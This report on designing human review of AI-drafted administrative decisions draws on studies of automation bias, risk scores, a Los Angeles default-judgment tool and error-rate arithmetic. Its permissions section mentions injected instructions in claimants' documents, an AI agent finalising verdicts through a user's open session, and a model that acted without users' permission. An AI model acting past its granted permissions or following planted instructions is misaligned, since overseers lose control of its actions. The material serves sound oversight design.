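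Staff often didn't follow incorrect scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent otherwise. The displayed scores were in the same range for both groups, so staff must have been responding to something else. Their instinct was usually sound. Of the cases they sent on whose scores were too low, more than half led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

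Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the most serious cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They sent 66 per cent of all cases with that label for investigation and 57 per cent of those that had received it by mistake, a real but modest difference. In this study, a "wrong" score was one that differed, often only slightly, from the score the tool should have calculated. Neither score was a direct measure of whether a child was safe.

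### Drafts from language models, and missing flags

A language model gives reviewers reasons, which may be more persuasive than a bare score of 14. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from a language model. For one group, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered suggestions. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, but it clearly didn't stop the errors from affecting their reasoning.

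The problem may lie more with advice in general than with machines. In another experiment in the same review, doctors received the same wrong advice but were told it came from either an AI or a human expert. It harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. A draft refusal might therefore affect Pryce in much the same way if a respected colleague had written it. Offices have long tolerated that risk, and software makes it worse mainly by putting a draft on every file.

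Reviewers can also be misled when the AI fails to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but this is still the most worrying result for an office that chooses the checking role.

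### Correcting unfair recommendations

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by an AI. The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either. The AI designed to be fair reduced gender bias but not bias over nationality.

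The Commission's summaries differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that overseers were equally likely to follow either system and warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The earlier EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. Both can be true, since people can ignore two systems equally often, but they suggest different remedies. If professionals follow whatever the AI proposes, a fairer AI would solve most of the problem. If they mostly rely on their own judgment, the office also has to deal with their prejudices.

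Reviewers are badly placed to detect discrimination because they see one file at a time. A manager who reads that a woman's application is "below threshold" can't tell from her file that the software passed men with the same record. Sánchez makes a similar point about hospital alerts, which clinicians can't judge across a population because they see them one patient at a time. The office that runs the system should compare outcomes between groups.

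Reviewers can also add their own bias by choosing when to agree. In another experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues summarise, participants relied on an algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. This could make verdicts biased even when the algorithm has no racial bias.

### What judges do with risk scores

Judges seem harder to sway than radiologists. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They did not search the literature exhaustively, and nearly all the courts studied were American.

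The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Imai and colleagues and later Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed. The trial used 1,891 cases to test the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to recommend how strict a judge should be about release before trial. Judges who received the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time. The researchers detected no difference in quality between decisions made with and without the recommendation, whether they counted released people who then offended or people treated strictly who would not have offended. This held for both sexes and across racial groups.

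Judges would have reached many of the same decisions unaided, so the 70 per cent agreement rate overstates the recommendations' influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges did, mostly through unnecessary cash bail. The judges apparently rejected much of the bad advice and gained nothing from the rest. Still, with 1,891 cases and main outcomes that occurred in close to 30 per cent of them, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of three or four percentage points.

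Some of the older, weaker evidence suggests a larger influence. A meta-analysis of 22 studies by Viljoen and colleagues found that risk tools were associated with odds of imprisonment 0.63 times those without them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but it would lower an imprisonment rate of 50 per cent to about 39 per cent. A better reason to discount the finding is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

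Judges differ in how well they override an algorithm's score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm while others did worse. Both groups used information beyond the score. The judges who did better drew on relevant facts in the case reports, and were much less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though the address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

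Stevenson and Doleac found that sentencing judges in Virginia also often departed from a risk tool's recommendations. Age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards leniency, while Black defendants were more likely to get a longer sentence than the tool recommended. The tool's influence declined over the years, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were becoming dependent on it.

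Most risk-score tools are old statistical formulas that produce a number. A judge can disregard a number more easily than a drafted ruling, so the reassuring results on risk scores may not apply to drafted rulings.

### Whether the pair beats either alone

The usual defence of human confirmation is that a person and an AI together will do better than either would alone, and sometimes they do. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard arrangement of two human readers. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Sánchez considers this the strongest evidence of benefit, although the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

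The same review describes a trial with the opposite lesson, in which doctors gained almost nothing from an AI that did much better on its own. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a 2023 language model, now several generations old. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could well be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

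In Green and Chen's experiment on predictions about defendants, people who saw the algorithm's prediction were more accurate than people who didn't, but the algorithm alone was more accurate than either group. In the Dane County trial, however, the judges did better than the score, and showing them the score made no difference that the trial could detect.

These results undercut the common inference that an AI tool and an official will decide well together because the tool is right more often than officials are and the official has the last word. Both premises may be true, but if the AI is usually better, a reviewer who can't tell its good advice from its bad will bring the pair's accuracy down towards his own.

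Sánchez offers a plausible hypothesis for why mammography and open-ended diagnosis came out so differently, though neither trial tested it. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching it from scratch. The hypothesis fits Joan's case well, since "See the letter on page 9" is like a mark on an image and "savings exceed the limit" is like a diagnosis.

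### Why the results conflict

The studies that measured responses to wrong advice differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Study | Reviewers | How often the advice was wrong | What else reviewers could see | Result on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 150 lay people | 1 case in 3 | Witness statements | 39% right with the AI's rating on screen |
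| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 images | The mammogram | 20% to 46% right, rising with experience |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online participants | 4 of 7 tables | The table and the rules | 31% to 82% caught, by type of error |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare call staff | Unplanned, often slight errors | The call and the family's records | 43% of cases mislabelled "mandatory" not investigated |

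Extra information probably explains most of the success in Allegheny County. Staff had heard the call, and they could open the same administrative records that the tool drew on. When the fault made the tool treat a family as having no history with the service, staff could still read that history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest both as likely reasons but acknowledge that a retrospective study can't prove either. They also wonder whether staff who joined after the tool arrived would do as well, and every office should ask the same about its new recruits.

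A radiologist has no second source of that kind, because she and the AI look at the same image. When the image is ambiguous, the AI's suggestion can sway her either way. If Pryce has Joan's whole file, he resembles the call staff. If he has only the summary, he resembles the radiologist and may be worse off, because her image at least contains the evidence.

The effort required to disagree also matters, but its effect is less predictable. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. These participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, but a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. For emissions data, the two effects roughly offset each other. The missed errors would matter more in a benefits office, because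 missing a wrong refusal does far more harm than questioning a correct one.

Outside the laboratory, prison officials in Catalonia depart from RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending, only 3.2 per cent of the time, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite. A second person must validate any change they make. That requirement probably doesn't explain the low rate by itself, because the Allegheny staff also needed approval to ignore a "mandatory" label, and they left about a third of those cases uninvestigated. Needing approval seems to deter people most when they have little independent evidence to justify overriding the tool.

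Wrong advice was also far more common in the experiments than it should be in any tool that an office would buy. A better tool makes fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, partly because searchers who hardly ever find anything stop looking sooner. Test sets for radiologists can hide this rare-target effect by making cancer common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a test set in which half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds it in about 5 women in 1,000.

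Trust should have a similar effect, since a reviewer who has read 200 sound drafts has good reason to expect the next one to be sound. Beck and colleagues looked for an early version of this effect, but participants whose first three figures were all wrong caught no more of the later errors than those whose first three were all right. However, the task had only ten tables and took a few minutes, whereas Pryce's expectations would form over months.

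### Which design choices have support

There is good support for giving reviewers the original evidence, though none of these studies experimentally varied whether reviewers had it. The best field result comes from people who had the original records, and their success would be hard to explain without them. The office should use a drafting tool only if its reviewers can see the original evidence. If Pryce can't open Joan's enclosures, there is no reason to expect him to do better than the radiologists.

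The experiments also support having people record a verdict before they see the AI's, because they make better first judgments that way. This protects the final verdict less well unless the first judgment remains the default. The office should keep Pryce's original verdict on record and let a second person settle any disagreement with the AI that he finds difficult. Bringing in a second person is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but none of them tested it.

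Narrow prompts seem to work better than proposed conclusions. The Swedish trial supports this for images. The emissions experiment supports it indirectly, since people caught errors they could find by comparing two numbers but missed those they had to reason about. An AI checker could make some of these missed errors easy to find by comparison if it pointed to the document and quoted the rule beside it. It can't be relied on to do this for every error, so reviewers still need to be told plainly that there may be problems the checker hasn't flagged.

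Experienced reviewers are worth having, but their skills can decline if they stop using them. In the three months before their centres began using AI routinely, nineteen endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without it. In the following three months, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. Sánchez cautions that a before-and-after comparison can't rule out a change in the patients. Even so, having officials decide some claims without AI would take little effort and would guard against the same decline.

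In response to the mammography experiment, the EDPS suggested that organisations train users in the system's strengths and limits and show them how confident it is in each prediction. Both suggestions are sensible, but these studies don't provide enough evidence to rely on either, and the doctors with 20 hours of training were still misled. Explanations are no safer to rely on. According to Sánchez, they can increase trust without helping people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing staff the inputs behind each score might have exposed the fault, or might have convinced them that they didn't need to open the records.

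A small bonus had no effect in the emissions experiment, where Beck and colleagues offered 75 pence to the most accurate tenth of participants. Choosing sceptical reviewers might help more, because participants with a poor opinion of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. But fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about their attitudes, and the sceptics also rejected correct figures more often.

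Borrowing a catch rate from any of these studies would be riskier still. The rates range from 20 per cent for inexperienced radiologists to 82 per cent for volunteers looking for miscopied digits, and the difference has more to do with the task than with the people. If an office assumes that Pryce catches four errors in five but he catches one in three, more than three times as many wrong verdicts will get past him as the office expects.

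## Building the confirmation step

An office can't measure its catch rate until it has a confirmation step, so it has to design the first version on other grounds. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively, and a designer can use them as a checklist. Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the outcome. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to tell what to do and when. Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, so a reviewer must want to prevent wrong verdicts.

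Pryce, the benefits official, could fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. If a supervisor routinely reversed his overrides, he would lack causal power, and his "override" button would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. If he couldn't open the enclosures, he would lack epistemic access. By his sixtieth file of the day, he might be too tired for self-control, and a bonus for closing claims quickly could give him the wrong intentions.

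On this account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. If the office hid the letter from Joan, the claimant whose savings looked too high, Pryce can argue that he lacked epistemic access and should not take the blame as a moral crumple zone.

The conditions come from conceptual analysis, not an experiment, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. An office can use them to find faults in a design but not to certify it.

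### Choosing the reviewer

The ICO's *Human review*, a list of controls for organisations that use AI, calls for reviewers with suitable qualifications and training, a manageable caseload, and enough independence to influence senior managers. Job descriptions and reporting lines should reflect that independence. For example, a benefits office could have Pryce report to someone other than the manager responsible for the backlog.

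The office must also choose between an official who already knows the claimant and one who doesn't. An official who has met Joan may notice things that the file leaves out. But if he told her last week that her savings were too high, he has that statement to defend. For a first decision, the official who knows the claimant is usually the better choice. A re-evaluation can go back to Pryce if it concerns a wrong sum or an unread enclosure, but should go to somebody else if it concerns his judgment.

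Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts. In their example, a hiring manager must invite only the best candidates and also correct the system's unfairness, which requires inviting people who look weaker on paper. Pryce has a similar conflict if he must catch wrong refusals and also close thirty claims a day. The office can't remove this conflict entirely while claimants are waiting, but it can stop rewarding him for speed.

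The official must also have real power to decide. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study in which people oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A benefits office is a very different setting, but an official whose decisions have no effect may well stop trying to get them right.

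Training should include the software's actual mistakes. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. The doctors who took a 20-hour course still followed wrong advice, so we shouldn't expect too much from training, but showing Pryce five refusals in which the software had overlooked an enclosure would take little effort. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control with the job itself, which should be stimulating and leave the reviewer some autonomy. Giving Pryce some claims to decide from scratch would help with that.

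Someone other than Pryce should look for recurring errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task layer, where people do the work with the AI, from an oversight layer, where people monitor the work and can intervene. Pryce works in both layers because he decides claims with the software's help and corrects it as he goes. But he sees too few files to discover that the software always mishandles money held for relatives. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight must be explicitly assigned because it doesn't arise incidentally. The office should therefore appoint a named quality officer, let her see results across all claims, and give her the power to suspend the software.

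### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

Pryce should start with the form and enclosures Joan submitted, along with an index of the enclosures. An index is safer than a summary here because an entry for "letter from claimant's mother, page 9" at least shows him that the letter exists. Ordinary software can build the index from the scanned pages, so its contents don't depend on what the AI component rates as important.

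The office also has to remove hints. If likely refusals arrive in a separate queue, Pryce knows the recommendation before he starts reading. The EDPS points out that even the colours on a screen can make a reviewer more likely to accept a decision hastily.

He then records a provisional view before he sees the recommendation. The experiments on judging first support this order. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) also supports it, finding that a number influenced people's estimates less when they saw it after the background information than when they saw it before.

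Entering a provisional view takes time, and Sterz and colleagues report that people accept a system less readily when it forces them to think about the case first. The extra step is hard to justify for a parking refund that follows a fixed formula. Pryce may also learn to enter "eligible" on every file just to reach the recommendation. The office can detect this by checking whether his provisional view never varies while his final verdict always matches the software's.

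The person deciding also needs enough time after the recommendation appears. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. Their own estimate had a weight of 0.57 in the final answer and the AI's had 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48, so hurrying the experts removed most of the extra weight they gave their own judgment.

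When the recommendation appears, Pryce's own answers should stay in the boxes, with the software's beside them, so that keeping his view takes no extra work.

### Findings with the evidence attached

If the software recommends only "refuse", Pryce can't tell what to check. If it instead makes a finding on each legal requirement, he can see which fact the refusal depends on, and accept some findings and reject others. In Joan's case, the comparison might look like this:

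| Question | Software's finding | Passage | Pryce's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does her health prevent her from doing her job? | Yes | Doctor's report, page 4 | Yes |
| What is in her account? | 12,400 | Bank statement, page 7 | 12,400 |
| Does any of it belong to someone else? | Nothing found | None | Yes, 5,000 (letter, page 9) |
| Are her own savings below 10,000? | No | Follows from the figures above | Yes, 7,400 |

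The disagreement is about who owns the money, and the other figures follow from that by arithmetic, so Pryce doesn't have to reconsider Joan's back. The table also shows a weakness, because he can verify the balance by turning to page 7 but has to search the whole file to check a finding of "nothing found". The software should display such findings differently from those supported by a passage, and list the pages it searched.

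An omission from the list of questions affects every claim. If nobody thought to ask about other people's money, the software won't check for it and Pryce's form will have no row for it. A final open question about anything relevant that the list doesn't cover gives him somewhere to put the letter. Separate findings work well for a savings limit, but less well for waiving a debt because of hardship, where several weak reasons may be enough together.

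Each finding should come with a passage from the file, not just an explanation. A language model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on incorrect recommendations, while explanations that helped people check the answer against evidence could reduce this reliance. The paper also cites an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

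The Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates* argues that a court should be able to see what the system reviewed, which rule it applied, and why it flagged an issue or failed to. A failure to flag is the hardest to explain, and the most useful thing the software can provide in that case is probably a list of the pages it searched.

### Reasons, disagreements and the letter

Pryce now decides and records why, whether or not he agrees with the software. The ICO expects organisations to log every override and the reasons for it, as well as what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions. Logging only the overrides could discourage reviewers from making them. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after an override may leave the output unchanged if they think they couldn't explain the change well.

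A sentence and a page reference for the decisive finding should be enough. If Pryce overrides the refusal, he can write "5,000 belongs to claimant's mother, page 9". If he agrees with it, he might have to write "nothing in pages 1 to 14 shows that anyone else owns the money". He could hardly write that in good faith without looking at page 9. Writing these sentences takes time, which the office must include when it works out how many reviewers it needs.

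When Pryce disagrees with the software on an ordinary claim, his decision should stand without a supervisor's approval. When he is unsure, the claimant can often help faster than a colleague, and a phone call to Joan would clear up who owns the 5,000.

A second reviewer should check grave cases, whether or not Pryce agreed with the software. A case is grave when the person it concerns could lose something like a home or an only income. The software's confidence is a poor basis for choosing which cases get a second review, because Pryce is probably most likely to approve a mistake when the software is confident.

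The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In sequential review, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In parallel review, both decide without knowing each other's answer. The EDPS considers sequential review well suited to high-stakes administrative work, where there is time to deliberate. It is also cheaper. But a second official who sees Pryce's signature under the software's refusal has two reasons to agree with it. Parallel review therefore seems better for the most serious cases, if the office can afford to have two people read the whole file.

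If the two officials disagree, a third person has to decide. Using the software's recommendation to break the tie would let the software override one of the officials.

Correcting Joan's claim does not help the next claimant in her position, so Pryce needs an easy way to tell the quality officer about a mistake that might recur. If the officer suspends the software, she needs somewhere else to send the claims. The ICO suggests arranging a fallback in advance, such as manual processing, to give developers time to fix the fault.

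Joan then receives her letter. The EDPS wants explanations that let the person affected understand, review and challenge the decision, and the findings do this well. If the office had refused her, she could have seen at once from the findings that it had counted 12,400 instead of 7,400. The letter should give Pryce's own reasons and name him as the person who decided. It should also explain how to appeal, and how to report a simple mistake, such as a missed enclosure, without appealing.

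The office should tell every claimant that software made a recommendation, but it is harder to decide whether to disclose the recommendation itself. It may be valuable evidence for a refused claimant, especially if Pryce's reasons repeat it word for word. But in a dispute between two parties, the loser may appeal just because the software had favoured them, and a reviewer who expects that may avoid overriding the software. Releasing the recommendation only on request would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

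### The Default Assistant in Los Angeles

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County has worked with Stanford researchers on a tool that follows several of these principles. The tool deals with lawsuits by debt buyers, which are companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders and sue to collect them. If the defendant does not respond, the company can request a default judgment, which it may win unopposed. Only 6 per cent of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so there is usually nobody to point out a mistake.

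California law sets requirements for the debt buyer's papers, and court staff check them by hand. The staff receive as many as 30,000 requests a year and have about four minutes to verify more than a dozen requirements for each. The files that Worledge and colleagues collected averaged about 55 pages.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. Three trained research assistants checked every case independently, and the majority answer counted as correct. In 4 per cent of the cases, a major defect, such as a late filing, should have barred judgment. In 10 per cent, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount, and 32 per cent contained errors the company should have had to correct before judgment. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand such erroneous judgments a year.

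The audit's answer key is imperfect, because the assistants agreed only moderately on some requirements after the researchers corrected for chance. Stanford Law School calls the court a national leader for having staff check these requests for legal defects, so other courts may well do worse.

The Default Assistant covers seven requirements, each divided into smaller questions. It first converts the scanned file into text and stores it page by page. For each question, it retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant, and a language model picks out the quotations and tables that help answer it. The software then searches for each of these in the original file, replaces those it finds with the exact text from the file, and discards the rest. The model writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", only after this check, with an explanation that cites the remaining passages.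 The reviewer can click on a citation to open the original page. A requirement fails if the answer to any of its smaller questions is "Not Satisfied".

This procedure should prevent the kind of invention that undid the Québec arbitrator's award, because the search won't find a made-up quotation. But it can't prevent omissions. If the decisive page isn't retrieved, the finding can be wrong even when every quotation is genuine. Worledge and colleagues rarely saw such failures in their development cases, but they had only 20 and had used them to improve the tool.

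They then tested it on 66 law students, who trained for 80 minutes and had up to ten minutes per case. They assigned the students at random to work with or without the tool. Average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points with the tool, from roughly 88 to 94 per cent, and reviewing time fell by 25.9 per cent, or about 13 seconds per requirement. The tool helped most where students would otherwise have had to search many pages. They made 62 per cent fewer errors with it when judging whether the evidence supported the balance that the original lender had written off.

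These averages are a poor guide to how many wrong judgments the tool would prevent. Most requirements were satisfied, so reviewers could improve their accuracy by raising fewer false alarms. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have barred judgment. Students caught 8 of these without the tool and 9 with it. The difference was much larger where the company had asked for too much money. Students caught 11 of those 18 errors without the tool and 17 with it, which is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

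Students with the tool corrected most of its wrong recommendations, but they also accepted some where students without it had reached the right answer. The tool displayed its recommendations from the start, so the trial didn't test whether forming a provisional view first would have prevented these errors. The court could hardly expect staff to form an unaided view of 55 pages in four minutes, but it could display the cited passages first and reveal the recommendation after the reviewer has answered. This might preserve much of the time saved, if finding the passages is the slow part.

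Of the four conditions, the tool mainly improves epistemic access. Staff attorneys and judges keep causal power because they make the final decisions. Self-control depends on the workload, and a court that responded to the tool by allowing two minutes per file could lose any benefit. Intentions depend on how the court wants to use the time saved. Worledge and colleagues hope for more thorough review, but a court with a growing caseload may prefer to issue more judgments.

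The results could be better or worse with real court staff. Staff have often handled hundreds of these cases, while the students were new to them, but the students had more time and an explicit checklist, which is not standard practice at the court. Months of use could also lead people to trust the tool too much or too little. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, and Stanford University (2026) has announced new funding for the wider project, which began in 2024.

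When a student's ten minutes ran out in the trial, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. This affected only the students' scores, but in a real court "satisfied" counts against the defendant. If a reviewer ran out of time before checking whether the company had sued too late, that question would be resolved in the company's favour by default, and the record would show an ordinary finding. A third value, "not reviewed", would solve this, provided that the software refused to finalise any case that contained it.

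### Permissions that enforce the rule

The office should build the software so that only a person can finalise a verdict, even if its manual already says so. The AI component gets its own account, which can write to a recommendation field and file a request for re-evaluation but cannot write to the verdict field. The payment software reads only the verdict field, and only once the verdict is final. If a programmer connected the payment software to the recommendation field by mistake, the office would be automating its decisions without anyone having chosen to.

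Each case moves through a short list of states, and the software rejects any change that is not on the list.

| From | To | Who can make the change | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Provisional view | The assigned reviewer | Every question has an answer |
| Provisional view | Comparison | The software | The reviewer can no longer edit the provisional answers |
| Comparison | Decision | The assigned reviewer | The reviewer has given reasons and left nothing at "not reviewed" |
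| Decision | Final | The assigned reviewer, after signing in again | In a grave case, a second person has approved the same verdict |
| Any state before final | Open, with another reviewer | A timer or a supervisor | The deadline has passed |
| Final | Reopened | An authorised official | The official gives a written reason |
| Reopened | Provisional view | A reviewer | The old verdict stays in force until a new one is final |

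So few changes are permitted that a designer can check every possible route, and none leads to "final" without a reviewer's decision and signature. The timer can move a neglected case to another official but can't decide it, so a case is never approved just because nobody acted on it.

The list also has no way to finalise several cases at once. The office can still post its letters in a batch, because by then someone has decided each case. But if the quality officer discovers a year-long error in how the software treats money held for relatives, she should be able to reopen all the affected refusals together, since this takes nothing away from the claimants. The AI component may request that an official reopen a case but can't reopen one itself.

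Pryce signs in again when he finalises a verdict, preferably with a physical device such as a security key. Otherwise, an AI agent that can operate a web browser could finalise the verdict in Pryce's open session, using his permissions, however tightly the office has restricted the agent's own account. Administrators who can edit the database directly could also bypass the rule, so any such edit should require two people and leave a record.

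The log should keep every version of the case, including the provisional view, the recommendation with its passages, and all later changes. Nobody should be able to alter earlier entries. It should also record which version of the model and which list of questions the software used, so that the office can work out whom a faulty list affected. Such detailed logs have a drawback. Sterz and colleagues note that feeling accountable can make people more attentive but also more stressed, and Pryce will hurry if managers use the log to rank officials by speed.

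Using system permissions to prevent the AI component from finalising a case is more reliable than instructing it not to, because the permissions work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. With an instruction alone, the model would have to comply every time, including when a claimant's document contains text that resembles a new instruction. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

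Permissions are also easier to test. A tester can sign in with the AI component's account, try to write a verdict, and check that the software refuses. The office should repeat this test after every update, since a supplier's new version may have broader permissions than the old one.

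## Calculating reviewers' workload and the errors that remain

Permissions can ensure that a person decides every case, but the person's verdicts may still be no better than the software's drafts. An office can estimate any improvement with a few rates and some multiplication. The two main examples below use invented rates. An office should replace these with its own, because the results depend heavily on them.

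### When the AI drafts the verdicts

Suppose the software drafts 10,000 verdicts and gets 5 per cent, or 500, of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong drafts, which leaves 200. They also change 2 per cent of the 9,500 right drafts into wrong verdicts, which adds 190. The office therefore finalises 390 wrong verdicts, 110 fewer than if it had accepted every draft.

Now suppose the office halves the time per file and the catch rate falls to 30 per cent. Reviewers then miss 350 wrong drafts, and the same 190 wrongful changes bring the total to 540 wrong decisions. The office would have done better to accept every draft. It may not notice, because it can point to 150 genuine corrections, and in the records the 190 wrongful changes also look like careful review.

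Review reduces the number of errors only if it removes more than it adds:

catch rate × AI error rate > wrongful-change rate × (1 − AI error rate)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.02 × 0.95, or 0.019. Dividing by the AI error rate of 0.05 gives 0.38, so reviewers must catch more than 38 per cent of the wrong drafts. The table gives the break-even catch rate for other cases.

| AI error rate | If reviewers spoil 2% of right drafts | If they spoil 0.5% |
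|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 38% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 98% | 24.5% |
| 1% | Impossible | 49.5% |

Better software makes review harder to justify by this measure, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts that they might wrongly change. An office with good software should first try to reduce these wrongful changes. Asking Pryce, the benefits official, to cite a page when he changes a finding should help, because he can't easily cite one for a hunch.

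Wrongful changes can be far more common than 2 per cent. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of photographs that commercial face recognition software would accept as the same person. They caught about 91 per cent of the false matches at the loosest of three security settings and 79 per cent at the strictest. They also failed to accept a third of the true matches. At the strictest setting, such reviewers would reduce total errors only if roughly 30 per cent or more of the software's matches were false. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers chose difficult pairs, three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, and "not sure" counted as a rejection.

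The same experiment suggests that the catch rate isn't fixed. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but the remaining ones look more alike and are harder to catch. Reviewers' expectations can also affect the catch rate. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked drafts that were wrong 30 per cent of the time. Those told that the error rate was 3 per cent looked things up less often and let more errors through. Pryce might do the same after a supplier advertises an upgrade, so the office can't enter a lower AI error rate and leave the catch rate at 60 per cent.

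Some planning models, such as the one in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), assume that human reviewers are always right. The paper lists this assumption among its limitations. Under it, review can never add errors, so the model can't help an office determine whether its own review does.

### When the AI checks human verdicts

In the second example, people decide 10,000 cases first and get 1,000 (10 per cent) wrong. The software flags 700 (70 per cent) of the wrong verdicts and 900 (10 per cent) of the right ones. Officials therefore re-evaluate 1,600 verdicts, of which 44 per cent are wrong. They correct 560 (80 per cent) of the wrong verdicts they re-evaluate and wrongly change 27 (3 per cent) of the right ones. This leaves 467 errors: 300 that the software never flagged, 140 that officials failed to correct and 27 that they introduced.

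The two examples start with different numbers of errors, so this doesn't make checking worse than drafting. Review removes 22 per cent of the errors in the first example and 53 per cent in the second. Checking adds few new errors because officials reopen only 900 of the 9,000 correct verdicts. Its weakness is that nobody looks again at 300 wrong verdicts unless someone appeals.

Checking software often gives each verdict a score and flags those that score above a threshold the office sets. A lower threshold catches more wrong verdicts but gives reviewers more work.

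| Threshold | Wrong verdicts flagged | Right verdicts flagged | Re-evaluations | Justified | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 2% | 580 | 69% | 685 |
| Middle | 70% | 10% | 1,600 | 44% | 467 |
| Low | 90% | 40% | 4,500 | 20% | 388 |

If a re-evaluation takes 15 minutes, moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 255 hours of work and prevents 218 errors, or a little over an hour per error. Moving from the middle to the low one adds another 725 hours and prevents only 79 more errors, or about nine hours per error. That may still be worthwhile if an error can make someone lose their home.

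But the table assumes that officials correct 80 per cent of the wrong verdicts they re-evaluate, however many false alarms they receive. At the low threshold, four out of five flags are false, so Pryce may stop taking them seriously. If he corrects only 70 per cent, 478 errors remain, and the office would have nearly tripled the work and ended up with slightly more errors than at the middle threshold.

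A false-alarm rate of 40 per cent is plausible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of other AI systems' work, and in one comparison the overseer raised false alarms on 39 per cent of correct work. When it also received a detailed record of how the other system had worked, it missed fewer errors, but false alarms rose to 60 per cent. At that rate, Pryce's office would have to re-evaluate at least 5,400 correct verdicts. Linking each piece of evidence to the option it concerned cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points, which is another reason to attach passages to findings.

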